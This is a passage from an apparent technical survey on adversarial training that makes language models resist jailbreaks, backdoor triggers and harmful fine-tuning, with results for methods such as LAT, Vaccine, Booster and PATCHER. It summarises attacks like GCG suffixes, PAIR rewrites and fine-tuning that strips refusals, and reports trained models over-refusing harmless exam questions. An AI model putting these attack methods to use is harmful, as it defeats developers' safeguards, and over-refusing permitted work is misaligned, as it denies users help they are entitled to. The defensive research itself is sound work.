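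Search effort mattered less here than it did for images. Training with a single large step, rather than ten small ones, lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points and reduced the model's usefulness slightly more than ten-step training did. Mądry and colleagues found that one-step training at a large ε gave no robustness against multi-step attacks. The radius for Gemma may be small enough to avoid that problem, but a single run on one model doesn't establish this.

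The trained models resisted only attacks that kept the embedding perturbation within a radius. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed this limit, the attack succeeded against every model, including the trained ones.

### Protection and refusals in the same models

The table below shows results for four models before and after CAT. The attack success rates come from 40 harmful requests. The last column counts refusals of 5,700 MMLU questions in chat format, 100 from each of 57 subjects.

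| Model | Radius ε | GCG success | PAIR success | MMLU refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.1 or 0.3 | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 0 → 5 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.1 or 0.3 | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 0 → 20 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.05 | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 0 → 20 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.075 | 75% → 5% | 87.5% → 10% | 0 → 217 |

The R2D2 model refused 308 of the same questions (5.4%). Zephyr-7B refused none before CAT and 3.8% after it. MMLU consists of exam questions, so nearly all of these refusals are errors. Xhonneux and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained the word "sorry", which misses refusals that don't use that word.

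These figures compare training methods rather than radii. R2D2 perturbs a suffix of tokens and has no embedding radius, and its developers started from a different version of the model. The rows of the table differ in the model as well as in ε. Of the two 7-billion-parameter models, the one trained at ε = 0.075 refused eleven times as many questions as the one trained at 0.05, but Gemma was trained with a larger ε than either and refused five. To isolate the radius's effect on refusals, a developer would have to train the same model at several radii and count refusals at each.

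Zephyr-7B shows by far the largest drop in PAIR's success rate and by far the most refusals. It may have become better at recognising rewritten harmful requests, or it may refuse more requests of all kinds. PAIR's success rate alone doesn't show which.

Some over-refusal comes from the training data. The harmful requests in the training set are mostly commands, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that models trained on them react to the grammar of a request. The R2D2 model often refused harmless commands, including a request for a story, but answered the same request when it was phrased as a polite question. It also answered a harmful request phrased politely. Changing the perturbation strength would be unlikely to correct both the refusal of harmless commands and the compliance with harmful questions.

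### Latent adversarial training

For LAT, the model is split into two parts at a chosen layer. The first part, f, turns the prompt x into activations, and the second, g, turns the activations into an answer. The perturbation δ goes in between, and the inner search takes one of two forms:

$$\text{untargeted: }\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\qquad\text{targeted: }\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

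The untargeted search drives the model away from the desired answer y but towards no particular answer, while the targeted search drives it towards a specific harmful answer ỹ.

Casper and colleagues used the untargeted form. After trying several layers, they settled on an early one, layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat and layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier. They also clipped the perturbed activations to the range of values found in the current batch of data, to keep the search away from irrelevant regions. Clipping also limits the perturbation, and at a large ε it may restrict the search more than ε does. Two training runs with the same ε could then differ in their real training strength.

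Casper and colleagues ran latent adversarial training (LAT) at several perturbation strengths ε and plotted ordinary performance against robustness for many checkpoints. They did the same for embedding perturbations and for random perturbations of equal size. In the image experiments, every point on the best trade-off curve came from LAT. In text classification, the advantage was about 1%. The results on Llama-2 depended on the data. One test measured whether training removed planted backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. LAT removed the same backdoors better than embedding perturbations with one dataset and worse with another. In some configurations, both methods made a backdoor harder to remove. A developer can use plots like these to see which trade-offs are possible, but still has to find the right ε for a new model by trial. Casper and colleagues acknowledge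 that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret and that they know of no principled way to choose it.

Sheshadri and colleagues developed the targeted form. In their experiments on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, they perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, and only at the positions of the prompt's tokens. If c is the refusal, r the harmful answer and P the probability that the perturbed model gives to each, the attack and the defence have mirror-image losses:

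$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\log P(r)-\log\big(1-P(c)\big)\qquad L_{\text{defence}}=-\log P(c)-\log\big(1-P(r)\big)$$

The second part of the defence loss is an away term, but it flattens as P(r) approaches zero, so it needs no cut-off. Xhonneux and colleagues had tried this form for embedding perturbations and got a considerably worse trade-off, so a choice that works for one kind of perturbation may not suit another.

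A third term preserves normal behaviour and uses no perturbation. For Llama-2, it trains the model on good answers to harmless requests, while for Llama-3 it penalises any change in the probabilities that the original model gave to such answers. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the penalty generally preserved ability better. They suggest this is because a capable model can give better answers than the examples it would otherwise learn to copy.

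They chose the radii by a sweep in every experiment but don't list the values. For Llama-3-8B, they compare the original model with two versions given refusal training, one without perturbations and one with both embedding and latent perturbations.

| Llama-3-8B | Original | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
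| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Success when the attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |

The perturbations lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points and had almost no adverse effect on refusals. PAIR succeeded more often after refusal training alone than before it, so the perturbations had an effect beyond that of the refusal examples. The last column combines two kinds of perturbation, so it doesn't show how much LAT added to the embedding perturbations.

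Llama-2-7B-chat answered 97.6% of harmless requests before refusal training. It answered 93.6% after refusal training alone, 94.4% with embedding perturbations added, and 96.2% with latent perturbations added as well. The standard errors range from about 1.6 to 3.5 points, so the order of the three trained models may be due to chance. But there is no sign that the perturbations caused the extra refusals, since the model trained without them refused at least as often as the other two.

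Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted LAT on Llama-3. The untargeted version damaged general ability less and protected about as well or slightly worse against most attacks, but it did much worse against GCG and attacks that supply the start of the answer. An untargeted search accepts any departure from the refusal, including nonsense, so it probably misses perturbations within the same radius that would produce harmful answers.

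### How protection carries over from one unit to another

The developer trains against perturbations within a set distance in embedding or activation space, but the attacker later uses tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues' embedding radius is too small to contain most token changes. Two token embeddings of average length at roughly right angles are about 1.4 average lengths apart, and a radius of 0.1 average lengths covers about 7% of that distance. The perturbed request therefore stays close to the original and never becomes a different text. Yet GCG's success rate fell sharply in all four models in the table above.

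These results are most consistent with both kinds of perturbation exploiting the same weakness. A suffix has to push the model's internal state from refusing towards complying, and an embedding perturbation does this more directly. If so, training that makes the refusal harder to dislodge would help against both. Xhonneux and colleagues support this explanation with a correlation of 0.99 between their models' losses under embedding attacks and under GCG. Their reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size gives with only four data points, so the true relation could be much weaker.

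The weaker results for PAIR fit this explanation. PAIR rewrites the whole request, often as a story or a role-play, and the model may no longer recognise it as harmful. In that case, training the model to refuse more firmly doesn't help. On Phi-3-Mini, CAT left PAIR's success rate unchanged while CAPO reduced it from 40% to 0%, so the loss function can matter a great deal against PAIR.

LAT can also protect against triggers the developer has never seen. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five backdoored models to prefer harmless answers, with and without latent perturbations, and did not use the triggers in training. They scored the answers with a model that rates safety, with higher scores meaning safer answers. With the trigger present, one of the backdoored models scored −12.9 before this training, −8.7 after training without perturbations and 2.7 after LAT. LAT lowered its MMLU score by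 less than one point.

LAT also gives some protection against attacks on the weights. After removing hazardous knowledge from a model, Sheshadri and colleagues retrained it repeatedly on two examples of that knowledge. This restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance when they had removed the knowledge without LAT, and 59.9% when they had used it. An improvement of 15 points is modest against such a small attack. Other methods, such as Vaccine, perturb embeddings specifically to resist fine-tuning.

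Training against one type of attack can make a model less robust to others. Casper and colleagues trained an image classifier against small pixel changes and tested it on 18 other types of attack. Most of the resulting checkpoints were less robust to those attacks than the classifier was before this training. Increasing the training strength measured in one unit therefore doesn't guarantee even slight protection against attacks measured in another.

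### Training on short suffixes against long attacks

When training and attack both use suffixes, both strengths can be measured by suffix length. Fu and colleagues concluded that training on suffixes of length of order √M is enough to withstand an attack suffix of length M. A developer who wants to withstand suffixes four times as long would therefore only need to double the training length.

The proof concerns a much simpler system than a language model, a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear step. Its prompt contains N solved examples, each a list of d numbers x with the answer y = w·x, followed by a query to solve. The weights w change from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer them from the examples. To maximize the squared error on the query, the attacker adds M more examples and can shift each x by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm.

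Fu and colleagues make further assumptions to keep the problem solvable. Training minimises a formula that is always at least as large as the true worst-case loss, starts from specially chosen weights and continues indefinitely. The suffixes can't be longer than the order of N, and ε is of order √d. The error under attack is then at most

$$K\left[\,d+\frac{d^2}{N}+N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4}\right]$$

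K is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, and the last term in the brackets makes the bound grow with the ratio √M_test/M_train. Adversarial training shrinks the model's weights, as it did in the linear regression of Mehrabi and colleagues, and for long enough suffixes the weights are roughly proportional to 1/M_train². The damage an attack does to the squared error depends on the square of the weights times the square of the attack length. It therefore scales roughly as M_test²/M_train⁴, which is the fourth power of √M_test/M_train, and this is why the ratio contains a square root.

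The bound is loose. A model that always answers zero has an average error of Tr(Λ)/2, where Tr(Λ) is the total variance of the inputs. The formula above comes from a more exact bound that is never below 2Tr(Λ), which is four times as high. The theorem therefore limits the extra damage from longer suffixes but doesn't guarantee that the model does better than always answering zero.

If M_train is c times √M_test, the last term stays at N²/c⁴ however long the attack is, but this can still be large because of the factor N². To cancel N², c would have to be about √N, which would make the training suffix about as long as the attack suffix or longer. The advantage is therefore that the required training length grows more slowly than the attack length when the prompt size is fixed.

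The training length that the rule recommends depends on c, and the theory doesn't give its value. Suppose a developer finds that training with 20 tokens gives acceptable protection against suffixes of 100. Then c is 2, and the developer would need to train with 40 tokens to protect against suffixes of 400. If the same training gives acceptable protection only against suffixes of 25 tokens, c is 4 and the developer would need 80. The value of c will vary with the model, the attacker's search effort and the success rate that the developer is willing to accept. A developer can use the rule to extrapolate from a measurement, but must still take the measurement and guess M.

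Fu and colleagues tested the idea on five language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model with GCG suffixes of six lengths (M_train), from 5 to 50 tokens, and attacked it with suffixes of eight lengths (M_test), from 5 to 120 tokens. Under GCG attacks, the correlation between the attack success rate and √M_test/M_train was above 0.7 for every model. Training with 20-token suffixes lowered the attack success rate by at least 30% against all suffixes of up to 120 tokens. For Vicuna-7B, one of the five models, training took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes.

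This is good evidence that training on short suffixes helps against long ones. It is weaker evidence for the square root, because any success rate that rises with attack length and falls with training length would also correlate with M_test/M_train. The 48 points per model come from only six trained versions, so they are not independent, and the reported significance is probably overstated.

The correlation did not carry over consistently to other suffix searches. For two of them, it mostly disappeared because the trained models resisted nearly every attempt. On Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.26 for one of the two remaining searches and zero for the other, although the attack success rate stayed at or below 50%.

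Against attacks that don't use a suffix, most of the benefit came from the first few tokens of the training suffix. PAIR, which rewrites requests, succeeded against Vicuna-7B 84% of the time before training, 42% after training with 20 tokens and 55% after training with 50. On Qwen2.5-7B, its success rate fell from 71% to 17% at 10 tokens but was 26% at 50. A role-play attack, by contrast, fell from 76% to zero on Vicuna-7B once the training suffix reached 20 tokens. If the real attacker rewrites requests, doubling the suffix length gives the developer no extra protection.

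Training also made the models less useful, but their answers were still rated better in quality than those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, close to half the time or more.

### Why a larger embedding radius should help against tokens

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* extends the same simplified model to embeddings by adding a matrix W that converts each input x into an embedding Wx. During training, the adversary shifts the embeddings of the examples by up to ε. At test time, the attacker shifts the inputs of the last M examples instead. The two perturbations are therefore measured in different units, as they are in continuous adversarial training and a real attack. This setup leads to the bound mentioned earlier, which falls as the embedding radius ε grows.

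In a linear model, the two units are related through σ, the largest singular value of W, which is the most that W can stretch any input. An input shift of size s moves the embedding by at most σ·s, so an embedding radius of ε covers every input shift up to ε/σ. If σ is 2, an embedding radius of 1 covers input shifts up to 0.5, and doubling the radius doubles that limit.

Real suffix attacks lack this property because they add tokens instead of shifting what is already in the prompt, and because real tokens come from a fixed list, so they can't move by small amounts. A developer therefore can't use σ to convert a number of suffix tokens into a value of ε.

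A developer also cannot use the bound to decide when to stop increasing the radius ε. The bound keeps falling as ε grows, but the Gemma sweep shows that a model can lose all its usefulness, so developers have to measure that loss in experiments. The paper does improve the trade-off at a given ε. The bound is lowest when the singular values of the embedding matrix are neither very large nor very small, so the improved method adds a penalty on their variance to the training loss. In tests on six language models and six attacks, this gave a better balance of robustness and usefulness than ordinary continuous adversarial training. Some of the usefulness lost at a given ε therefore depends on the shape of the embedding space, which training can change.

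### Whether a norm ball is the right limit

All of these methods allow any perturbation inside a ball of radius ε, so the size limit is the same in every direction. But activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose their standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A perturbation of length 1 counts as the same training strength in both, but it is a tenth of a standard deviation in the first, which occurs all the time, and ten standard deviations in the second, which may never have occurred.

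One remedy, called whitening, is to rescale the space so that activations vary equally in every direction, apply the limit there and convert the result back. Sheshadri and colleagues tried it when training a model to forget the Harry Potter books. Compared with matching training without LAT, LAT lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points without whitening and raised it by 0.8 points with whitening. But the model forgot less with whitening. When the prompt included a summary of the books, its familiarity score was 0.119 with whitening and 0.039 without. The whitened experiment also used a more restricted way of updating the weights, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. The simpler rescaling that Casper and colleagues tested made no clear difference.

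The radius also depends on the layer. In another experiment on removing knowledge, Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbations at an earlier layer needed a smaller ε, because a larger one let the adversary keep the model from forgetting anything. A small change at an early layer passes through more of the network and can grow. An ε that worked at one layer is therefore a poor starting point for another, and comparing latent radii between papers is nearly meaningless unless the model and layer are the same.

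Even a well-scaled distance doesn't measure change in meaning, so a small perturbation may turn a harmful request into a harmless one, while a larger one may change only its tone. Training treats refusal as the correct response to every perturbed harmful request. If a perturbation moves the activations to where a harmless request would put them, the model learns to refuse harmless requests. A targeted search makes this less likely because it selects perturbations that produce the harmful answer, which a harmless request wouldn't produce. The risk is greater with an untargeted search at a large radius.

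Researchers disagree about the value of training on states that no prompt can produce. The Oxford project mentioned earlier describes it as wasted capacity. Casper and colleagues consider these states the source of LAT's value, because a search that is not restricted to reachable states can trigger a failure without finding the prompt that causes it. Their backdoor experiments give this view some support, though not consistently. Which view is right probably depends on ε, since a larger ball includes more states that no prompt produces. A limit based on meaning would address the Oxford project's objection more directly than any limit on distance, but it requires a way to measure meaning during training. A norm is appealing largely because it needs only a simple calculation at each step.

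## Perturbing the weights to prepare for harmful fine-tuning

An attacker who can train a model further can remove its refusals altogether, without a clever prompt. This is called harmful fine-tuning. It can happen to a model whose weights anyone can download, or through a paid service that trains a copy of the model on examples customers upload. Customers can also do it by accident if their data contain harmful examples.

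Developers build an alignment-stage defence into a model during safety training, before anyone else fine-tunes the model. This requires extra compute only once, whereas a defence that works during the user's fine-tuning requires it for every customer and cannot protect downloaded weights. However, developers have to set the alignment-stage defence's strength without seeing the data that users will later train on.

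### What the developer cannot know

At alignment time, the developer doesn't know what share of the user's examples will be harmful, how many training steps the user will run, or the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. In *Booster*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of the first two. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B to label film reviews as positive or negative, using the SST2 dataset, and mixed in harmful requests with harmful answers from the BeaverTails dataset. Training went through the data 20 times in batches of ten, so 1,000 examples meant 2,000 steps. They then gave the model 1,000 new harmful requests and calculated its harmful score, which is the share of answers that a classifier marked as unsafe.

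| User's data | Harmful examples | Plain safety training | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of 500 | 50 | 13.6% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| 5% of 1,000 | 50 | 21.9% | 12.1% | 4.8% |
| 10% of 1,000 | 100 | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 15% of 1,000 | 150 | 49.3% | 44.1% | 14.2% |
| 10% of 1,500 | 150 | 63.9% | 53.6% | 20.1% |
| 20% of 1,000 | 200 | 61.7% | 55.2% | 25.5% |
| 10% of 2,000 | 200 | 74.0% | 66.7% | 33.6% |
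| 10% of 2,500 | 250 | 75.3% | 73.8% | 50.9% |

Vaccine and Booster are two alignment-stage defences. The number of harmful examples accounts for much, but not all, of the damage. When two runs had the same number of harmful examples, the one with more harmless examples, and therefore more steps, ended with the higher harmful score under all three methods.

A developer who tested Booster only under the settings in the third row would see a harmful score of 8.3%. The score is 50.9% with 2.5 times as much data and the same proportion of harmful examples.

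### Vaccine: a radius for the shift in activations

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) developed Vaccine after comparing a model's hidden activations on its safety-training examples before and after a user's fine-tuning. The activations had shifted, and they had shifted further when more of the user's data was harmful. This happens because fine-tuning changes the weights. If it changes a single layer's weight matrix from W to W + ΔW, the layer's output for an input x changes from Wx to Wx + ΔWx. The developer can simulate this shift in the activations without running an attack.

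The training problem has the same nested form as adversarial training for images:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(w,\epsilon;\,x_i,y_i),\qquad \epsilon=(\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_L)$$

Here x_i is a harmful request, y_i is a safe answer, and ε_l is the shift added to the output of layer l. Vaccine uses no harmful answers. The radius ρ limits the combined size of the shifts across all L layers. The inner search takes a single step because a linear approximation gives the worst shift directly. Each ε_l points along the gradient at its layer, and layers with larger gradients get a larger share of ρ. Each training step takes two passes through the model and about twice the usual time. Vaccine resembles LAT, except that Vaccine's perturbation represents a later change to the weights.

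In the sweep over ρ, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on SST2 with a harmful share of 10% and scored 500 harmful requests.

| Radius ρ | Harmful score | Accuracy on the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.4% | 94.4% |
| 0.1 | 56.8% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 54.4% | 94.4% |
| 2 | 49.0% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 46.2% | 92.8% |
| 10 | 44.2% | 89.0% |

With 500 requests, each harmful score has a sampling error of about 2 points, so the score showed no measurable change until ρ passed 1. As ρ rose from 1 to 10, the harmful score fell by about 10 points and task accuracy fell by about 5.

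Raising ρ above 2 seems to have brought little further benefit, judging by the loss on the safety examples. During the user's fine-tuning, this loss rose by 0.040 for the model trained at ρ = 0.01, but by only 0.001 for those trained at 2, 5 and 10. Going from 2 to 10 also raised the starting loss from 0.0051 to 0.0077. This looks like over-protection, although the harmful score did fall a little further.

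Vaccine's protection is modest in absolute terms. Its harmful score was 9.8 points lower than that of plain safety training when 5% of the user's data was harmful, and 3.4 points lower when 20% was. Even when the data contained no harmful examples, the harmful score was 48.6% with plain safety training and 42.4% with Vaccine, so the attack did not cause most of the unsafe answers in the sweep.

Huang and colleagues also replaced the worst-case shift with random noise. Strong enough noise gave by far the lowest harmful score, 16.6%, but task accuracy dropped to 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing between two labels.

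### Booster: one simulated harmful step

Booster perturbs the weights themselves. The developer needs harmful requests with harmful answers as well as safe ones, and minimises

$$f(w)+\lambda\left[h(w)-h\!\left(w-\alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right)\right]$$

f is the loss on safe answers and h is the loss on harmful ones, which falls as the model becomes more likely to give them. The second h is the harmful loss after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning. Because the formula divides the gradient by its own length, the step always moves the weights by a distance of exactly α. The bracket is therefore the amount the model learns from one harmful step of that size, and λ sets how much training tries to reduce it. Each update needs three gradients: one on safe answers, one on harmful answers, and one on harmful answers after the simulated step. Alignment takes about three times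 as long as plain safety training.

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) interprets the same update differently. It looks for weights around which the harmful loss is flat, and measures flatness by the largest drop in h within a ball of radius ρ. Its one-step search for that drop is Booster's simulated step, so α acts as a radius in weight space. *Antibody* recalculates λ at every training step, and Booster is the special case in which λ stays constant.

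Both α and λ control the strength, and for small steps they have nearly the same effect. The drop in h over a short distance α is about α‖∇h(w)‖, so the added term is about λα‖∇h(w)‖ and only the product λα matters. The sweeps by Huang and colleagues show where this stops being true. The table below lists their results in order of λα. The test attack again uses 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful.

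| λα | Step α | Weight λ | Harmful score | Accuracy on the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 31.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.6% | 93.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 | 4.7% | 92.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 8.3% | 93.2% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 5.2% | 93.5% |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 72.4% | 92.7% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 50 | 23.4% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 78.0% | 89.1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 77.2% | 93.6% |

At a product of about 2, raising λ gives a harmful score of 5.2%, while raising α gives 72.4%. A step of 0.5 probably goes well beyond the region where the gradient describes the harmful loss, so it no longer resembles a real fine-tuning step. Huang and colleagues also report that training can become unstable at that step size.

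The differences among the good settings mean little, because a separate test with what appear to be the default settings, α = 0.1 and λ = 5, gave a harmful score of 4.0% instead of 8.3%.

Too much strength makes Booster's models less safe, whereas in the image and embedding experiments it made models less useful. At α = 0.5, the harmful score is more than twice what it is with no defence. One likely reason is that a model that already gives harmful answers has little left to learn from harmful examples, which also makes the bracket small. Only the safety loss f works against this outcome, and a large λ outweighs it. Booster's models started the user's fine-tuning with a lower harmful loss than models with plain safety training, which is consistent with this explanation. Accuracy on the user's task stayed above 92% at α = 0.5, so a developer who watched only accuracy would not notice the failure.

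The simulated step also needs enough harmful examples. With 50 at alignment, the harmful score after the attack was 5.1%. The score was 54.0% with 20 examples and 65.9% with five, both worse than with no defence.

### Combining the two

Since Vaccine perturbs activations and Booster perturbs weights, a developer can apply both in the same training step. Huang and colleagues tried this in the Booster experiments, using only 500 safety examples. Averaged over five user dataset sizes, the harmful score was 62.1% for Vaccine, 45.1% for Booster and 41.2% for the combination. The combination's task accuracy was 0.7 points lower than Booster's.

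Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, built a similar combination and varied its two strengths separately. They aligned Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuned it on 500 harmful examples and no harmless ones. They measured how often the model still refused and how harmful OpenAI's moderation tool rated its answers (lower is safer).

| Setting varied | Value | Refusals after the attack | Moderation score | Answers flagged |
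|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ (with λ = 0.001) | 0.5 | 40% | 0.340 | 50% |
| | 1 | 20% | 0.352 | 40% |
| | 2 | 40% | 0.329 | 40% |
| | 4 | 40% | 0.221 | 30% |
| λ (with ρ = 2) | 0.0001 | 30% | 0.362 | 50% |
| | 0.001 | 40% | 0.329 | 40% |
| | 0.01 | 30% | 0.338 | 40% |
| | 0.1 | 30% | 0.283 | 20% |

A larger ρ was associated with less harmful content but had no consistent effect on refusals. In the main comparison, the combination had the best moderation score (0.315, against 0.401 for Booster alone), but the model trained with Booster alone refused more often (50% against 20%). Akram and colleagues suggest that perturbing activations mainly affects what the model writes, while perturbing weights mainly preserves its tendency to refuse.

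The evidence for this is thin, as they acknowledge. They used ten prompts, so one changed answer moves the refusal rate by 10 percentage points, and they ran each configuration once without fixing the random seed. When they retrained the default configuration, its refusal rate was 40% instead of 20%. They did not compare against an undefended model or measure performance on a user's task.

The values of ρ and λ are also hard to compare with those in the original papers. Vaccine shares one radius among all layers, while Akram and colleagues shift each layer by ρ. Across the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, their ρ = 2 gives a combined norm of about 11, which is more than the largest radius in Vaccine's own sweep. Their default λ is 5,000 times smaller than Booster's. The largest λ they tried, 0.1, is the smallest positive value that Huang and colleagues tested, and it gave little protection in those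 tests. Akram and colleagues' sweep may therefore have missed the values of λ at which Booster's term has much effect.

### TAR and PATCHER: simulating a longer attack

A real attacker takes hundreds or thousands of fine-tuning steps, and a single simulated step may poorly predict their combined effect. Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR, simulates a whole sequence of steps. For each update of the defended model, it fine-tunes a copy on harmful data, then computes how to change the original weights so that the attacked copy would still be safe.

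*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives the official TAR recipe for refusals. The recipe simulates 64-step attacks at three learning rates, the largest 20 times the smallest, and weights resistance to tampering four times as heavily as preserving ordinary behaviour. TAR's training strength therefore depends on at least three settings: the number of attack steps, the range of learning rates and the weight on tamper resistance. Lengthening the attack takes a lot of compute because each update of the defended model requires a new simulated attack.

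PATCHER, the method introduced in the same 2026 paper, reduces this cost by reusing each simulated attack. It alternates between two stages:

1. In the attack stage, it fine-tunes a copy of the current model on harmful data for T_train steps. The difference between the copy's weights and the original ones is the attack vector δ.
2. In the defence stage, it trains the model on safe answers for k steps. Half of the loss comes from the model as it stands, θ, and half from the model with the attack vector added, θ + δ.

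In the main experiments, each of the 15 cycles has 300 attack steps (T_train) and 1,000 defence steps (k), which makes 4,500 attack steps overall. Running a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defence steps would take 4.5 million. PATCHER's full run takes 2.25 times as long as plain safety training. PATCHER does not limit the size of δ, so its training strength is the number of attack steps.

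PATCHER's half-and-half split also matters. Giving more weight to θ + δ lowered the ASR further, but it also made the model's loss on safe answers lower with the attack vector than without it. Training had begun to favour the attacked model over the one users would receive. With all the weight on θ + δ, the model sometimes wrote incoherent answers.

### The bound on gradient error

PATCHER's developers support longer simulated attacks with a theorem about the direction in which training moves the weights. Let z_T(θ) be the weights after T attack steps starting from θ, and let L₊ be the loss on safe answers. A defender who expects an attack of T_test steps wants to lower L₊(z_{T_test}(θ)) by changing θ. Computing the exact gradient would mean tracing the effect of θ through every attack step. The defender instead attacks for T_train steps, takes the gradient of L₊ at the weights reached and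 applies it to θ. The relative error σ is the distance between this gradient and the exact one, divided by the length of the exact one. The theorem gives

$$\sigma(\theta)\ \le\ \eta\Big(M_-T_{\text{test}}+M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\Big)+O(\eta^2)$$

η is the learning rate. M₋ and M₊ limit how quickly the gradients of the attacker's loss and the safety loss can change as the weights move. G is the largest ratio between the sizes of those two gradients over the steps that the simulation leaves out.

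The two parts come from two shortcuts. The first is to ignore how each attack step changes the effect of θ on the final weights, which adds an error of up to ηM₋ for each of the T_test steps. The second is to stop the simulated attack early. Each missing step would have moved the weights a little further and changed the safety gradient by up to a fraction ηM₊G. Raising T_train reduces only the second part, so some error remains in the bound even when T_train equals T_test.

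Suppose that ηM₋ is 0.00005, ηM₊G is 0.0001 and the attack lasts 2,000 steps. Without the η² terms, the bound is 0.295 for a simulated attack of 50 steps, 0.27 for 300 steps and 0.1 for 2,000 steps.

The theorem assumes that the simulated and real attacks use the same data and learning rate, and that T_train is no larger than T_test. It therefore doesn't cover cases where the simulated attack is longer than the real one, such as when a developer simulates 2,000 steps and the real attack takes 100. It also bounds the error of a gradient, which is only indirectly related to ASR or loss of usefulness.

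The bound is probably too loose to mean much for a real model. An error below 1 guarantees that a small enough step along the approximate gradient still improves safety after the attack. At the experiments' learning rate of 0.00001 and with 2,000 attack steps, the first part of the bound alone exceeds 1 once M₋ is above 50. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments use the AdamW optimiser, which rescales each step.

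### How many simulated steps helped

For the main experiment, PATCHER's developers first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, to follow ordinary instructions. The test attack fine-tuned all the model's weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples from BeaverTails and 800 maths problems from GSM8K. Another model, Qwen3-Max, then graded the answers to 250 harmful prompts from the AdvBench test set, and only the most harmful grade counted as a success for the attack.

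| Defence | ASR on AdvBench |
|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 56.0% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% |
| Booster | 57.4% |
| TAR | 91.2% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% |

These are averages over five runs. When trained against an attack of 300 steps, PATCHER withstood one nearly seven times as long fairly well. With a T_train of 50, it gave no robust protection. Protection improved quickly as T_train rose from 50 to 300, and then the gains became smaller.

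The shape of the curve doesn't fit PATCHER's theorem, though its developers see the early improvement as support for it. The theorem's bound falls by the same amount for every extra simulated step, whatever the constants are, so going from 300 steps to 2,000 should reduce it 6.8 times as much as going from 50 to 300. In the experiment, most of the benefit came between 50 and 300 steps. The developers attribute this to differences between the attacker's data and the defender's, which make the real and simulated attacks drift apart until a longer simulation no longer gets closer to the real attack. If so, increasing T_train stops helping well before it reaches the length of the real attack, and the point at which it stops depends on how well the developer has guessed the attacker's data.

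Reusing the attack vector for longer also weakened the protection. The ASR on AdvBench was 8.8% when k was 200, 11.0% when it was 500 and 18.2% when it was 1,000. The main results use a k of 1,000, which was the least protective of the three settings and took the least compute.

The figures for the other defences come from runs by PATCHER's developers. They searched for new settings for Vaccine and Booster and chose ρ = 20 for Vaccine, twice the largest value in its original sweep, which shows how poorly a radius transfers between models. They limited TAR to 250 updates of the defended model to match the amount of training the other methods received. For Llama3-8B, they ran out of memory, so they tested the checkpoint that TAR's developers had released. That checkpoint did better than plain safety training on two of the three test sets, so the shortened training may explain part of TAR's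 poor result on the smaller model. Vaccine and Booster were designed for LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

PATCHER's lead depends heavily on the grader. When four other models graded the same attack, the ASR on AdvBench was 14.0% to 21.9% for PATCHER, close to the original figure, and 19.5% to 31.1% for plain safety training, far below the original 56.0%. Averaged over three test sets, PATCHER's advantage with these graders was only 3 to 6 points. A student who labelled 200 AdvBench answers by hand judged 51 to be harmful. The original grader, Qwen3-Max, had flagged 54, including 42 of those 51. This gives the original grader some support, but it doesn't explain why the other graders' results differ from its results so much more for plain safety training than for PATCHER.

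Over-protecting a model with weight perturbations may also harm honest customers, because a model that resists harmful training may also resist useful training. After LoRA fine-tuning at the standard learning rate, accuracy on maths problems was 16.0% for the model with plain safety training, 8.0% for Booster, 16.6% for PATCHER and 29.1% for Vaccine. Booster shows the expected drop in accuracy, but PATCHER does not, at least at 300 simulated steps.

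Training against weight changes also helped against attacks made through the prompt. GCG, the suffix search, succeeded on 53.5% of requests after plain safety training, 47.0% after LAT and 15.0% after PATCHER. The search ran for only 50 iterations, so a longer one would probably succeed more often against all three.

### Mismatches other than the number of steps

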